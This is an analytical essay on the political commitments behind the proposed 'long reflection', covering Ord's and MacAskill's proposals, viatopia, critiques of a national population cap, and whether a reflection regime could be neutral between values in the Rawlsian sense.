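# The Political Commitments Built into a Long Reflection

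## What is a long reflection, and why was it proposed?

The long reflection is a proposed period, lasting anywhere from centuries to a million years, in which humanity would work out what is valuable before doing anything it cannot undo. The usual example of such an act is settling other star systems. The idea comes from effective altruism, a movement that asks how people can do the most good with the resources they have. The idea's best-known advocates are the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who co-founded Giving What We Can, one of the movement's first organisations. MacAskill described the idea under that name in interviews during 2018. Ord then discussed it in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on dangers that could end or permanently cripple human civilisation.

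### Ord's three phases

Ord's book sets out a three-phase strategy for humanity: reach existential security, hold the long reflection, then achieve humanity's potential. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, from the same year as the book, Ord compares the sequence to fire safety. People first put out the fires and fit alarms and sprinklers, then work out how best to use what they have, and only then use it.

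Existential security is Ord's term for a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. Such a catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an inescapable dystopia. *What is existential security*, a forum post, reproduces a calculation of Ord's that shows why a low risk per century may not be enough. If the risk fell to 1% per century and stayed there, civilisation would last another hundred centuries on average. If each century's risk were instead a tenth lower than the last (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the risks would add up to only about 10% over all time, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be a little above 90%. The post adds a case Ord doesn't include, in which a constant risk can also provide existential security if it is small enough, since one chance in 100 trillion per year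 comes to about 1% over a trillion years.

On either version, somebody has to keep the risk low for as long as civilisation lasts, which Ord expects will require major changes in norms and institutions. The work of the first phase therefore continues throughout the second.

Ord's aim for the second phase is ambitious. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on the book, quotes passages that describe it as reaching a final answer to the question of which future is best for humanity. That might be the true answer, if moral questions have true answers. If they don't, it would be whatever people would converge on under ideal reflection, or, if even convergence proves impossible, the best available conciliation between the remaining views. In an endnote, Ord considers deals in which rival worldviews divide up the galaxies.

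All of this describes what humanity would do if it acted as one coordinated agent, a standpoint Ord calls the perspective of humanity. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, asked whether a worldwide conversation about the best future would just turn into politics, with all its current tribalism. Ord largely granted the point. He expected fights and thought present political discourse was nowhere near good enough, but he hoped for a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, rather than a truce that reflected who happened to be powerful when the fighting stopped. The three phases do not explain how a divided humanity would reach such a consensus, and perhaps Ord never meant them to. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, a later essay in favour of the idea, he has said that he did not intend a very exact proposal.

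### MacAskill's accounts, and the length of the wait

MacAskill gave an early account to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*. He pictured a world with almost no extinction risk and with technology and knowledge far beyond today's, in which ten billion people spend 10,000 years debating what has value, without colonizing space in the meantime. Part of the appeal was political, because people whose values lead them to want different futures might all agree to aim for a time in which to settle the matter. MacAskill wanted to lock in as little as possible. He would not commit to one moral method, only to things that look good on nearly any view, such as higher intelligence, more empathy and more cooperation.

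By September of that year, in Future of Life Institute's *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*, the proposed period had grown to perhaps a million years. MacAskill also said it would be reckless for a society with obedient AI systems running its economy to simply tell them to find out what is right and do it, because that would close every other option at once. He thought this despite his sympathy for the view that there are moral truths to find. He would have the machines supply arguments and leave the judgement to people, or hand the judgement over very gradually. Asked how likely the whole scheme was, he thought it very unlikely.

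On the Lex Fridman Podcast, William MacAskill called the long reflection an indirect utopia. He argued that since nobody knows what the ideal society is, people should aim for a society that is free of urgent problems and can find out. His 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*, moves further toward open-ended inquiry. It compares history to molten glass, which people can shape only until it sets, and argues for a morally exploratory world. A sympathetic reviewer in Prospect described the remedy in terms of "meta-values", dispositions like reason and empathy that help a society improve its morals whatever it now believes about particular issues. MacAskill has since broadened the goal again, to what he calls viatopia, an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future.

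Even excluding the shortest, the proposed lengths for a long reflection differ by a factor of about ten thousand. The EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* lists several, including those proposed by Wei Dai, who writes on philosophy and AI, and by Hilary Greaves and colleagues in a research agenda for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

| Who | Proposed length |
|---|---|
| MacAskill, January 2018 | 10,000 years, or tens of thousands |
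| MacAskill, September 2018 | perhaps a million years |
| Dai, 2019 | thousands or millions of years |
| Greaves and colleagues, 2019 | perhaps tens of thousands of years |
| Ord, 2020 | centuries, or more |
| *For A Deep Reflection* | possibly a few years, with AI doing much of the thinking |

These are guesses, as Ord says of his own. The choice among them matters for politics because governments have kept moratoria going for a few years or a few decades, but no state has lasted ten thousand years.

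### The argument for waiting

The case for a long reflection runs roughly like this:

1. Present moral views probably contain serious errors.
2. Some of the choices ahead may be impossible to reverse.
3. The future may be so long that a delay costs very little of it.
4. So people should put off the irreversible choices, keep their options open and think first.

MacAskill draws his evidence for moral error from history. Aristotle spent much of his life on ethics but defended slavery. Kant was an early proponent of democracy and international cooperation, but he also thought that women had no place in civil society and that some races had more moral worth than others. It would be odd if the present generation were the first to avoid mistakes this serious. *For A Deep Reflection* makes the point with a thought experiment. People who had spread across the galaxy a few centuries ago might have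 taken slavery with them, and people who set out today might take factory farming.

Moral errors that look small now could also become large. MacAskill gives the example of two utilitarian theories, one based on pleasure and the other on satisfied preferences. Today, following either theory leads to much the same actions, because getting what one wants generally feels good. Without today's technological limits, followers of the two theories might fill the universe with quite different things.

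The second premise concerns lock-in, a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become extremely hard to change for a very long time. MacAskill thinks the typewriter keyboard layout is a bad example of this, though a popular one. He told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that someone who expected to type for a million years would take the trouble to switch to whatever layout worked best. He looked for other cases of technological lock-in and found almost no plausible ones. Real lock-in seems to need something that stops later people from switching. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists as candidates a permanent world government and decisions about the legal rights of digital beings and the allocation of resources in space.

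The paper also shows how such a choice could do more harm than good. Suppose a strong world government would remove a 1% chance that terrorists kill everyone with engineered germs, but would make society more authoritarian and less diverse, and so lower the value of civilisation by 5% at every later time. The expected value of the future would be 99% of what it might have been without the government, but only 95% with it, and nobody could reverse the choice.

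That example is a problem for Ord's sequence as well. The wiki article reports an objection from Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson that getting rid of nearly all existential risk would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space and the enhancement of human minds, which are the decisions people were supposed to reflect on first. MacAskill's lock-in paradox, that keeping values open may mean locking some institutions in, is closely related. The objection doesn't undermine the case for caution, but it makes it much less plausible that the world could become secure with all its large questions still open.

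The premises are connected to the conclusion by option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open so that people can make it later with better knowledge. A town that is unsure whether its old forest is worth more standing or felled can fell it next year, but it cannot restore the forest once it is gone. Even if felling looks slightly better today, waiting may be wiser, provided the town will learn something in the meantime and loses little by waiting.

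MacAskill's reason for thinking this wait cheap is one of proportion. The Earth may stay habitable for another half a billion years or more, and stars will burn for about a hundred trillion. A million years is 0.2% of the first figure and a hundred-millionth of the second. He compares the delay to the time a person spends thinking before choosing a career. (Counting the galaxies that drift out of reach meanwhile raises the price, by an amount people dispute.)

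In a toy calculation, the case for a long reflection depends almost entirely on whether people think better during it than before it and whether its institutions hold, and hardly at all on its length. If two moral views are equally likely to be true, and a future that follows the wrong one is worth nothing, then acting now has an expected value of half that of a future that follows the right one. Waiting 10,000 years out of a billion gives up 0.001% of the future, so reflection is worthwhile if it raises the chance of picking the right view from 50% to anything above 50.0005%. But the reflection could also break down or be captured by a faction. If the future would then be worth nothing too, and an intact reflection would raise the chance of a right answer to 90%, it must have at least a 56% chance of surviving intact to be worth starting.

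*The Long (Self-)Correction*, a post proposing a different name for the project, objects that the term "long reflection" makes a lack of thinking time sound like humanity's main problem, when the deeper problem may be human beings themselves. If so, ten thousand more years of the same habits might not help much.

The argument also draws on a view about value that its advocates mention less often. It is strongest if the best possible future is vastly better than a merely very good one, as MacAskill believes. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happy, free and peaceful lives on a restored Earth or beyond it, and grants that by ordinary moral intuitions this has a significant fraction of the value any future could have. Someone who trusts those intuitions has less to gain from a long search for something better, and might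 reasonably want to start building the common-sense utopia. The argument does not seem to require belief in moral truth. *For A Deep Reflection* points out that a person can deny that beauty is objective and still think that careful planning makes a garden, or a universe, more beautiful.

### A period, a condition or a habit

Writers use the phrase for three different things, and the political demands of each differ.

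A long reflection can mean a period with a start, an end and a rule against certain acts in between. Ord's second phase and MacAskill's 10,000 years both fit this description. Somebody has to declare such a period open, enforce its rule and decide when it is over.

"Long reflection" can also mean a state of society in which people are safe, well informed and good at revising their views. The indirect utopia and the morally exploratory world are examples. Such a society has to be maintained, but it has no set end date and can exist to a greater or lesser degree.

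A long reflection can also mean an activity that goes on within ordinary history. *Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024) quotes Owen Cotton-Barratt, who avoids the term "long reflection" because reflection might never form a distinct phase, and people might keep reflecting into the deep future, taking up new and perhaps local questions as they arise. This version requires the least of governments, but it also does the least to stop anyone from acting irreversibly while others are still thinking, the danger that led to the proposal for a special period.

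### Why an open answer is not enough

Supporters can fairly say that the proposal takes no side on what the best future is. But a long reflection in the sense of a protected period would need a reflection regime, meaning the institutions, rules and enforcement that create the period and keep it safe. Any particular set of these would suit some people better than others, so the proposal is not neutral in every respect, and people of some creeds may not accept it.

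One of the measures in *Beyond Existential Risk* is an explicit temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space. The ban assumes no theory of the good, but it burdens people whose values give them reason to expand soon more than people who are happy to stay where they are. Whoever enforces it gains power over everyone who might break it, and may come to like that power. Ending the ban on a fixed date favours the views that happen to be ahead on that date, while requiring consensus to end it favours anyone content with things as they are.

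*Reading List Preview* raises a doubt more basic than any of these by asking who Ord's "we" refers to. The people who join a long discussion of value are the sort who like discussing it, and they may come to believe that anyone who disagrees hasn't reflected enough. On this view, choosing reflection as the method already leaves out some people's values.

The question is whether anyone could write the rules of a long reflection, enforce them and end them without favouring some values over others. If nobody could, the next questions are which values the regime would favour and who would have agreed to that.

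## What institutions would run it?

Nobody seems to have drafted a full constitution for a long reflection, but its two main advocates, MacAskill and Ord, have published parts of one. In a few pages of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill lists rules for a society that is still exploring its morals. Ord writes less about daily life and more about international bodies. MacAskill's later writing on viatopia adds a list of things such a society should have and a procedure states might use to set one up.

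### The rules in *What We Owe the Future*

MacAskill thinks a society can improve its morals partly by letting people try different ways of living and seeing the results. He therefore wants more cultural and intellectual diversity than exists now, and arrangements under which cultural evolution favours better views rather than merely stronger ones. *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, notes that this draws on John Stuart Mill, who argued that liberty lets ideas compete until the best ones win. MacAskill's view directly supports two of his rules: free speech, which lets better ideas spread, and fairly free migration, which lets people leave bad societies for better ones. He also likes charter cities, which a state allows to run under different laws from the rest of the country.

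A steady flow of migrants into a society is some evidence of its merits, because moving there takes more commitment than praising it from abroad. Migrants spend money and leave behind friends and often a language. MacAskill doesn't treat other kinds of success as evidence in this way, since having more children than its neighbours or a faster-growing economy doesn't make a society morally better.

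His other rules restrain power. He would discourage everyone from lying, bullshitting and brainwashing, and make them off limits to people in political office and similar positions. He would also prevent any culture from becoming able to conquer the rest by economic or military means, which he suggests might require international norms or laws to stop any one country from becoming too populous. He would have people wait many centuries before settling other star systems, although by February 2026 he had given 80,000 Hours a more modest example, a ban until 2100.

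In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022), the political philosopher Eric Schliesser complains that MacAskill reduces political experiment to cultural and intellectual variety, and that the only political experiment MacAskill praises is Deng Xiaoping's charter cities in China. The complaint seems fair about institutions, because recommending variety doesn't settle who may found a new society, on whose land, or what happens to people born there who dislike it.

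### Ord's minimal constraints

Ord treats the first two of his three phases as the design of a constitution for humanity. People usually manage risk by trial and error, which doesn't work when a single error could leave no chance to try again. He therefore wants institutions that have up-to-date information about coming dangers and can act on it decisively, sometimes with most of the world's countries acting together at short notice. The options he considers range from slightly improving minor agencies to reforming the UN Security Council to creating entirely new bodies.

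He does not call for a world government with a single point of control, because it might become a global tyranny or make bad values permanent. He guesses that humanity would be safer with only the binding international constraints needed to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone's future.

Even a short list of constraints could give somebody a lot of power. *What is existential security* quotes a passage from Ord's book that calls for a strict risk budget covering the whole future, which each generation must use with great care. Somebody would have to track how much of the budget had been used. If the total were 10%, and the leaders of one century wanted to run an experiment with a 1% chance of catastrophe, they would be asking for about a tenth of all the risk humanity could ever take. A body that could refuse them would be among the most important in the world.

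The minimal constraints Ord proposes for reaching existential security could be far too weak for the long reflection that follows. His examples of bold and possibly irreversible steps that people should think through first include genetic improvement of human biology. A clinic that edits embryos threatens nobody's survival, so a regime concerned only with survival could allow it, but one that protected reflection would have to stop it and every similar clinic in every country.

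### Viatopia

MacAskill set out his broader idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay on what people should aim for once AI far exceeds human ability. He contrasts viatopia with two rivals. Utopians choose an ideal society and try to build it directly, but their descendants have usually found the choice appalling. "Protopians", the futurist Kevin Kelly's term, solve the most urgent problem and then the next, so they have no way to rank several enormous problems that arrive together. Viatopia is an intermediate state for a society that may not know where it ought to end up but can still reach a better position from which to work that out.

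To say what the higher ground consists of, MacAskill borrows from John Rawls, the American political philosopher, who used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, wealth and freedom of thought. Societal primary goods would benefit a society whatever future its members have in mind. Whether they are as neutral as that sounds is a separate question. MacAskill's provisional list has five:

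- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other competition that leaves everyone worse off
- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

He then adds conditions that would help a society steer. It should keep a wide variety of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and enable them to do it well. Its collective debates should let better arguments win over time, and its decision procedures should help people get what they value. The whole structure should be stable enough that it "cannot be easily overturned".

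This is broader than the earlier proposal, since the long reflection becomes one of several candidates for viatopia. Another is the "meta-utopia" of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, in which many communities pursue their own ideals, anyone may leave, and no community may impose its ideal on another. MacAskill also drops the requirement that the reflection be long. He explains in a note to the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, that AI might do much of the thinking quickly.

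Another note formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go from today. A society with a 60% chance of such an outcome and a 40% chance of a worthless one would qualify, but a society certain to achieve 45% of that outcome's value would not.

The definition includes no institutions. A wise dictator could satisfy it if the odds of a good outcome were high enough, though MacAskill deliberately leaves room for the view that coming to power in a bad way would spoil the result. So nearly all the political content is in the lists, which he calls illustrative. MacAskill himself firmly opposes dictatorship. He told Wiblin that any single ruler would probably hold the wrong moral views even after reflecting, and would be less likely to reflect well in the first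 place.

MacAskill's most concrete procedure is in Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*. Once AI systems match human ability and reliably do what people intend, the country that leads in AI would invite representatives of every country to a constitutional convention. They would have one month to write a constitution covering issues such as AI rights and the allocation of resources in space. If a month is too short, they could adopt a one-year temporary constitution and then renegotiate. The reflection might last thousands of years if the delegates insist on doing all the thinking themselves, or months if they trust AI advisers. MacAskill calls the idea radical but thinks it much more feasible than asking for a pause of centuries at the outset. It depends on the most powerful state in the world choosing to invite the others.

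### The rules side by side

MacAskill and Ord leave most of the enforcement open. The last column below is an inference from what each rule would take.

| Rule | What it permits | What it forbids | Who would have to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural and intellectual diversity | New communities, creeds and charter cities | Forcing everyone into one culture | National governments, with some outside check on how they treat minorities |
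| Free speech | Arguing for any view, including that the reflection should end | Censorship | National courts |
| Fairly free migration | Leaving one society and joining another | Bans on leaving, and most closed borders | Every state, probably under a treaty |
| No lying or brainwashing by the powerful | Open persuasion | Deception by people in office | Courts or auditors that the government doesn't control |
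| No dominant culture | Growth that leaves other cultures secure | The power to conquer everyone else | An alliance of the other states, or a body stronger than any state |
| Cap on national population (a possibility only) | Growth up to the limit | Further immigration, further births, or both | An international body with access to censuses and borders |
| No settlement of other stars yet | Work closer to home | Missions to settle other systems | Whoever can inspect and stop launches |
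| Ord's minimal constraints | Anything that doesn't endanger humanity's future | Acts in one country that put everyone at risk | International agencies, or a reformed Security Council |
| Stability of viatopia's structures | Change by the agreed procedure | Quick or easy repeal | A constitutional court or something like it |

### Where the rules conflict

MacAskill hopes that in his morally exploratory world, free choice would lead the best societies to win out over time. But the rule against dominance stops any society from becoming too powerful. The hope and the rule are compatible if good societies spread by imitation, since a hundred countries could copy Denmark's institutions without making Denmark powerful. However, that copying would make the world less diverse, and diversity was the first thing he wanted to increase.

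The ban on deception is hard to reconcile with free speech, because someone has to decide which of a minister's statements are lies. The government could clear its own members, while an independent court would have to rule on facts that the public debate was supposed to settle. Brainwashing is even harder to define. Many parents regard religious schooling as a duty to their children, and some of their neighbours regard it as indoctrination, so any legal definition would favour one side in an argument that the reflection exists to hold.

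The demand for stability raises MacAskill's lock-in paradox. He uses "lock-out" to mean fixing a process in place so that its results stay open, and gives the US Constitution as an example. The Constitution also shows the drawback, since an amendment needs the approval of three quarters of the states, and thirteen of the fifty can therefore block a change that all the others want.

Ord's and MacAskill's designs also conflict. An authority that could limit the population of a large country would have some control over families and borders, which is far more than the bare minimum.

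### The population cap

The cap has drawn the most detailed criticism of any of these rules, from the forum author Larks. Larks accepts that migration is good evidence about societies, and notes that the chance to flee has often limited how badly empires could treat their subjects. Communist states had to keep people in at gunpoint. But Larks objects that immigration also adds to a country's manpower, and so to its military strength. The cap may therefore close the countries that people most want to join.

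Larks thinks it is not entirely implausible that the United States could conquer the world today, especially with close allies such as Britain and Canada. If the rules of a long reflection took effect tomorrow, the US might have to halt immigration immediately and perhaps deport people. After that, nobody could use the number of immigrants to judge how attractive the country was.

The count could even be higher for the society that migrants like less. Suppose the population limit is 500 million, country A has 499 million people, and 50 million foreigners would like to move there. One million get in. If the other 49 million settle for country B, their second choice, B's intake is 49 times A's, and an observer who trusts migration figures will conclude that B is the better society. People who see a limit coming may also rush to get in first, as depositors do in a bank run, so the figures would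 reflect their fear of being shut out. If a population grows through births, Larks doubts that anyone could enforce the limit without atrocities.

One possible repair is for officials to count applications instead of arrivals, but arrivals were valuable evidence because moving takes much more effort than applying. Another is for a full country to split in two, or to open a charter city elsewhere under its own laws. But the halves might remain allies, and Larks assumes the limit would have to cover close alliances as well.

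Larks's American example needs some care. India and China each have about four times as many people as the United States, so both would be far over any single population limit low enough to stop American growth. To restrain the strongest country rather than the largest, the rule would have to weigh population by wealth and weapons, and then it might as well limit the weapons. This makes the cap look worse, though for a different reason, which is that population is a poor measure of the power to conquer.

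Larks also objects to MacAskill's comparison of the cap to antitrust law, which MacAskill says prevents any one company from dominating a market. Being a monopoly is legal in both the United States and the European Union. The law prohibits certain unfair ways of becoming one and certain conduct by existing monopolies. Hovenkamp (2026), in the University of Chicago Law Review, defends this approach on the grounds that most big firms grew by offering better products or lower prices, so the law should pursue anticompetitive behaviour and leave size alone. Applied to countries, the same principle would forbid gaining people through slavery but allow growth through births and voluntary immigration.

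So the analogy fails as an account of the law, but MacAskill could give it up and keep the cap. A court can punish a company that abuses its position because the state behind the court is much stronger than the company. Nobody could punish a country strong enough to conquer all the others, which is a reason to act before any misconduct. But that requires someone able to restrain the strongest country while it is still behaving well.

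Even without a cap, migration would be an imperfect guide. Larks describes a pleasant society that has few children and maintains its population by attracting people from a slightly less happy society with many children. The first looks better by net migration, although it couldn't exist without the second. A society that lived by extorting resources from its neighbours might also look attractive.

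### What the designs leave unsaid

None of these designs settles who would own what. The Reason reviewer found a case for free markets and limited government in MacAskill's book, and reported that MacAskill rejects an end to economic growth, comparing civilisation to a climber who must keep going up a cliff or tire and fall. Larks read some of the same passages and thought harsh limits on growth were a natural, though not certain, interpretation. The viatopia essay asks for abundance and gains from trade. A social democrat and a libertarian could both support these, but the list doesn't specify how to divide the abundance.

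It is also unclear who would take part. Ord compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, and *Reading List Preview* replies that most people alive then had nothing to do with it. MacAskill's convention gives seats to countries, so the Kurds would have no delegation of their own, and neither would the AIs whose rights the delegates were deciding. Another gap concerns people who don't want to explore. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (Schliesser 2023) distinguishes preserving a plurality of values, which MacAskill favours, from accepting deep and lasting moral disagreement, which means tolerating people who are closed-minded or morally cautious. A society could preserve a plurality of values and still treat such people as a problem to fix.

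The decision rule is also missing. If the convention had to be unanimous, any one of the United Nations' 193 members could block the constitution. If a simple majority were enough, 97 small states with less than a tenth of the world's people could pass it. Ord and MacAskill would both accept either agreement or trade between people who still disagree. Agreement requires a test of when enough people have agreed, and trade requires a starting allocation, where those who start with more can buy more of the future they prefer.

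The regime would also need an exit rule, which decides when it ends and who may end it. Ord's standard is that people should be sufficiently confident in the broad shape of their aim before each bold step, but this is of little use until someone has the job of applying it. MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, suggests that major new laws should lapse unless people renew them. That would fix the date of a vote, but not who votes or how many must agree. The default would also matter a lot, because if a deadlocked vote lets the ban on settling other stars lapse, anyone who wants to leave has a reason to keep the delegates from agreeing.

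## Can its design be neutral between values?

It's hard to think of a default for a deadlocked vote that would suit both people who want to settle other stars and people who want to stay. That alone doesn't make the regime biased in a way its defenders should mind, because a rule can be neutral in one sense but not in another.

### Three meanings of neutrality

Political philosophers worked out the differences mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, while arguing over whether a liberal state may take sides about how people should live. Supporters of neutrality saw it as religious tolerance extended to every dispute about the good life, according to Arneson, in *Liberal neutrality on the good* (2003), which is a critic's account. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), draws on Richard Arneson, Joseph Raz and Will Kymlicka to define three versions:

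- **Neutrality of aim:** the state does not try to make any particular view of the good life more or less successful.
- **Neutrality of justification:** the state's basic reasons for a policy include no judgement about the worth of any such view.
- **Neutrality of effect:** the state's policies do not in fact make some views more successful than others, or the state makes up the difference.

Following Raz, Patten counts a view as more successful if it has more followers, or if its followers find it easier to live by.

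A policy usually passes or fails the tests of aim and justification together, but it can pass one and fail the other. Suppose the officials of a reflection regime give money to an order of monks because monasteries calm a violent region. The policy fails the test of aim because the officials are trying to make the order flourish, but it passes the test of justification because their reason is peace, not the truth of the monks' religion.

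Hardly any law passes the test of effect. Patten, following Kymlicka and Arneson, notes that even basic liberal freedoms fail it, because a dull or unpopular way of life does worse when people are free to leave it. A fair distribution of income fails too, since it makes life harder for people with expensive tastes. Liberals don't usually think they owe these people compensation.

MacAskill and Ord therefore can't promise neutrality of effect, and it would be unfair to demand it of them. They could easily claim neutrality of aim, but it is worth little, since even a ban that destroyed a religion by accident would meet the standard. They need neutrality of justification, because they hope that people who want very different futures will all agree to wait, and a reason that assumes one of those futures is right will persuade only the people who already want it.

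Whether they have such a reason depends partly on whether the societal primary goods in MacAskill's viatopia essay for Forethought help every society, whatever its aims. They needn't help every society equally. But if the goods hinder some people's aims, anyone who insists on providing them must either rank those aims below others or give the people who lose out some other reason to accept the goods.

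Patten thinks neutrality of justification is too easy to satisfy. He imagines legislators who don't know whether the majority's religion is true but make it official because this will strengthen the state's authority. Their reason is neutral, yet members of other religions would hardly call the policy neutral.

He proposes a fourth version, neutrality of treatment, which requires the state to accommodate rival views equally. A town that opens its field to every team sport treats softball and cricket players alike, although the many softball players benefit and the cricketers are too few to form a team. If the town taxed one group's equipment at 25% and the other's at 15%, it would treat them unequally, even if nobody played less as a result.

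### The dispute over Rawls's primary goods

Rawls's critics raised the same problem about the idea that MacAskill borrows. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or view of the good life. Because people who don't know what they want have no goal to pursue, Rawls has them seek primary goods: basic rights, opportunities, the powers attached to offices, money, and the social conditions in which people can respect themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he first described these as goods that any rational person should want, whatever their plan of life.

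Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, explains why this claim matters. If some people hold views on which more wealth would be bad, then a person behind the veil can't know that seeking wealth is in their interest, because they might be one of those people.

Two critics denied in 1973 that Rawls's set-up was neutral between values. Thomas Nagel wrote that it seemed to presuppose "a liberal, individualistic conception" of the good, in which the best anyone can wish for is to follow their own path without interference. In *Moral neutrality and primary goods*, Adina Schwartz also found an individualistic bias. Wealth and liberty are more useful to someone with a private project than to someone whose idea of a good life requires a whole community to live in a certain way, and an ascetic may see wealth as an obstacle.

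Kis describes a society in which relatives and neighbours share claims on the same property, owe one another help, and draw their self-respect from belonging to a group they were born into. Rawls thinks self-respect comes from equal rights and from associations that people freely join. Someone who accepts his account already has a strong reason to prefer an individualist society to the one Kis describes.

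Allen Buchanan's 1975 reply is the closest of those Kis considers to the case for a long reflection. Buchanan argued that because any view of the good might be wrong, a rational person will want the freedom to discover that their own view is wrong, and resources flexible enough to serve whatever they come to believe next. This is very nearly the argument from option value, applied to a single life.

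Kis answers with the example of an ascetic who believes that, with so much misery in the world, a decent person must work hard and give away everything beyond bare subsistence. The ascetic admits they might become a hedonist in old age. By Buchanan's argument, they should save for that possibility, but then they would no longer be giving everything away. Kis also describes an old-fashioned conservative who admits to being fallible but fears that too much public criticism would destroy the tradition people live by. This conservative would rather allow free thought to a few discreet scholars than free speech to everyone. Both can accept that they may be wrong and still deny that wealth and liberty are the right precaution. Advice to keep options open is therefore not neutral, because some commitments require giving up or restricting options.

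Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989) defended the neutral state against the same charge of individualism. Kis quotes his argument that if socialists can't start a commune because too few people want to join, the fault lies with their powers of persuasion, not with the distribution of primary goods. Kis replies with the example of a village that lives by gifts. Some families with a surplus sell part of it, expecting everyone else to keep giving. When enough families do this, those in need must borrow, and their debts leave them no surplus to give in later years. The village stops living by gifts, although nobody chose that outcome.

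The story also casts doubt on MacAskill's use of migration as evidence. A thousand families could each have a good reason to leave a valley without any of them preferring that the valley be empty. Kis thinks the defenders of communal life are wrong, but he objects that nobody can show this from neutral premises.

Rawls answered his critics in several works. He had already written in *A Theory of Justice* that nobody has to accept more of the primary goods than they want. In "Fairness to Goodness" (1975), he replied that groups need wealth for their purposes as much as individuals do, and that a just society leaves room for religious and communal lives. In "The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good" (1988), he addressed the charge that his theory was arbitrarily biased towards individualism. That essay became part of *Political Liberalism* (1993), where he claims neutrality of aim for his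 theory but rejects neutrality of effect as impracticable. He also agrees with Isaiah Berlin that no society can make room for every way of life.

He also later redefined primary goods, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, as what people need to develop and use two capacities, the capacity to form and revise a view of their own good and the capacity for a sense of justice. This account is easier to defend than the claim that everyone wants these goods, but it rests on an ideal of the citizen that not everybody shares.

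Kis thinks Rawls gave up too much for this answer. Rawls's later theory is addressed to people who already live in constitutional democracies and share certain ideas about freedom and equality, so it can't show that democracy is better than its rivals. MacAskill would lose even more by giving the same answer, because Rawls could address only citizens of such states, but a ban on settling other stars would have to apply to everyone, including people who have never lived in a democracy and don't want to.

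### MacAskill's list, one good at a time

One of Rawls's better replies is that people can refuse wealth they don't want. That reply is unavailable to MacAskill, who applies Rawls's idea to whole societies, because a monk can refuse a salary but he and the novices he hopes to keep can't refuse to live in a rich society.

**Very low catastrophic risk** has the best claim to be neutral, because nearly every aim for the future requires somebody to be alive to pursue it. The exceptions are the aims of people who think human extinction would be good, and perhaps of believers who expect a divinely appointed end and think it impious to prevent one. The means of keeping the risk low are less neutral than the goal, since inspecting every biology laboratory is a greater burden on a community that values privacy than on one that doesn't.

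**The ability to coordinate** is almost as neutral, if it means avoiding wars that leave everyone worse off. But large states that can coordinate to keep the peace can also coordinate against a small sect they all dislike, which may have survived until then because they were quarrelling.

Gains from trade are attractive for a plan that leaves the final answer open, because two groups with different aims can both benefit. But the benefit depends on having something to sell and being willing to sell it. A people that regards its land as sacred gets little from a market in land. Trade can also end a way of life that its members would have liked to keep, as Kis's village shows.

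Scientific knowledge and technological capability help with almost any project, including projects aimed at other people. A society that wants to live by old techniques gains little from new ones and may lose a lot if its neighbours have them. Some people also think certain powers, such as designing one's children, are wrong to have at all.

**Material abundance** is the item closest to what Nagel and Schwartz attacked, and the weakest of the five. An ascetic society aims to do without abundance, so we can't say that abundance benefits a society whatever its aims. MacAskill could answer that abundance would let the ascetics feed the poor. That is a good reply to Kis's ascetic, who wants to relieve misery, but not to a hermit who thinks comfort corrupts anyone who has it.

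MacAskill presents the conditions that most resemble a long reflection, such as encouragement to reflect, separately from these five goods. So he doesn't claim that everyone would want those conditions whatever else they want. That is wise, because Kis's conservative wouldn't want them. But without them, the world would only be safe, rich and peaceful, and we would have no particular reason to expect its people to reflect.

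### Three communities under one set of rules

A hypothetical reflection regime applies the same rules for 1,000 years to three communities of 10 million people each. The first considers population growth sacred and grows by 2% a year, the second is ascetic, and the third is devoted to open inquiry. The rules include a population limit of 100 million per community, the kind of limit MacAskill raises as a possibility.

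| Rule or condition | Growing community | Ascetics | Inquirers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No settling of other stars | Lose the room they believe they must fill | Lose nothing they want | Gain time to think |
| Population limit | Must stop growing after about 116 years | Gain safety from a huge neighbour | Gain the same safety |
| Open borders | May win converts and lose children | Lose young people to richer neighbours | Gain most of those who move |
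| Free speech | May preach, but must put up with critics | Must let others praise comfort to the young | Gain what they live for |
| Material abundance | Can feed more children | Face a constant temptation | Can pay for leisure and laboratories |
| Very low catastrophic risk | Gain | Gain | Gain |

The growing community would spend the last 884 of the 1,000 years unable to do what its faith requires. Suppose also that 0.5% of the ascetics leave to join the inquirers each year, and that births match deaths in both places. After 1,000 years, about 67,000 ascetics remain and the inquirers have almost doubled to 19.9 million, although nobody has persecuted the ascetics or intended their decline.

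The inquirers do well throughout the period because its rules favour their way of life, but the rule for ending it may favour another. If everyone votes at the end on what to do with the stars, the growing community has five of every six votes. If each community has an equal say, the remaining 67,000 ascetics have as much influence as the community of 100 million.

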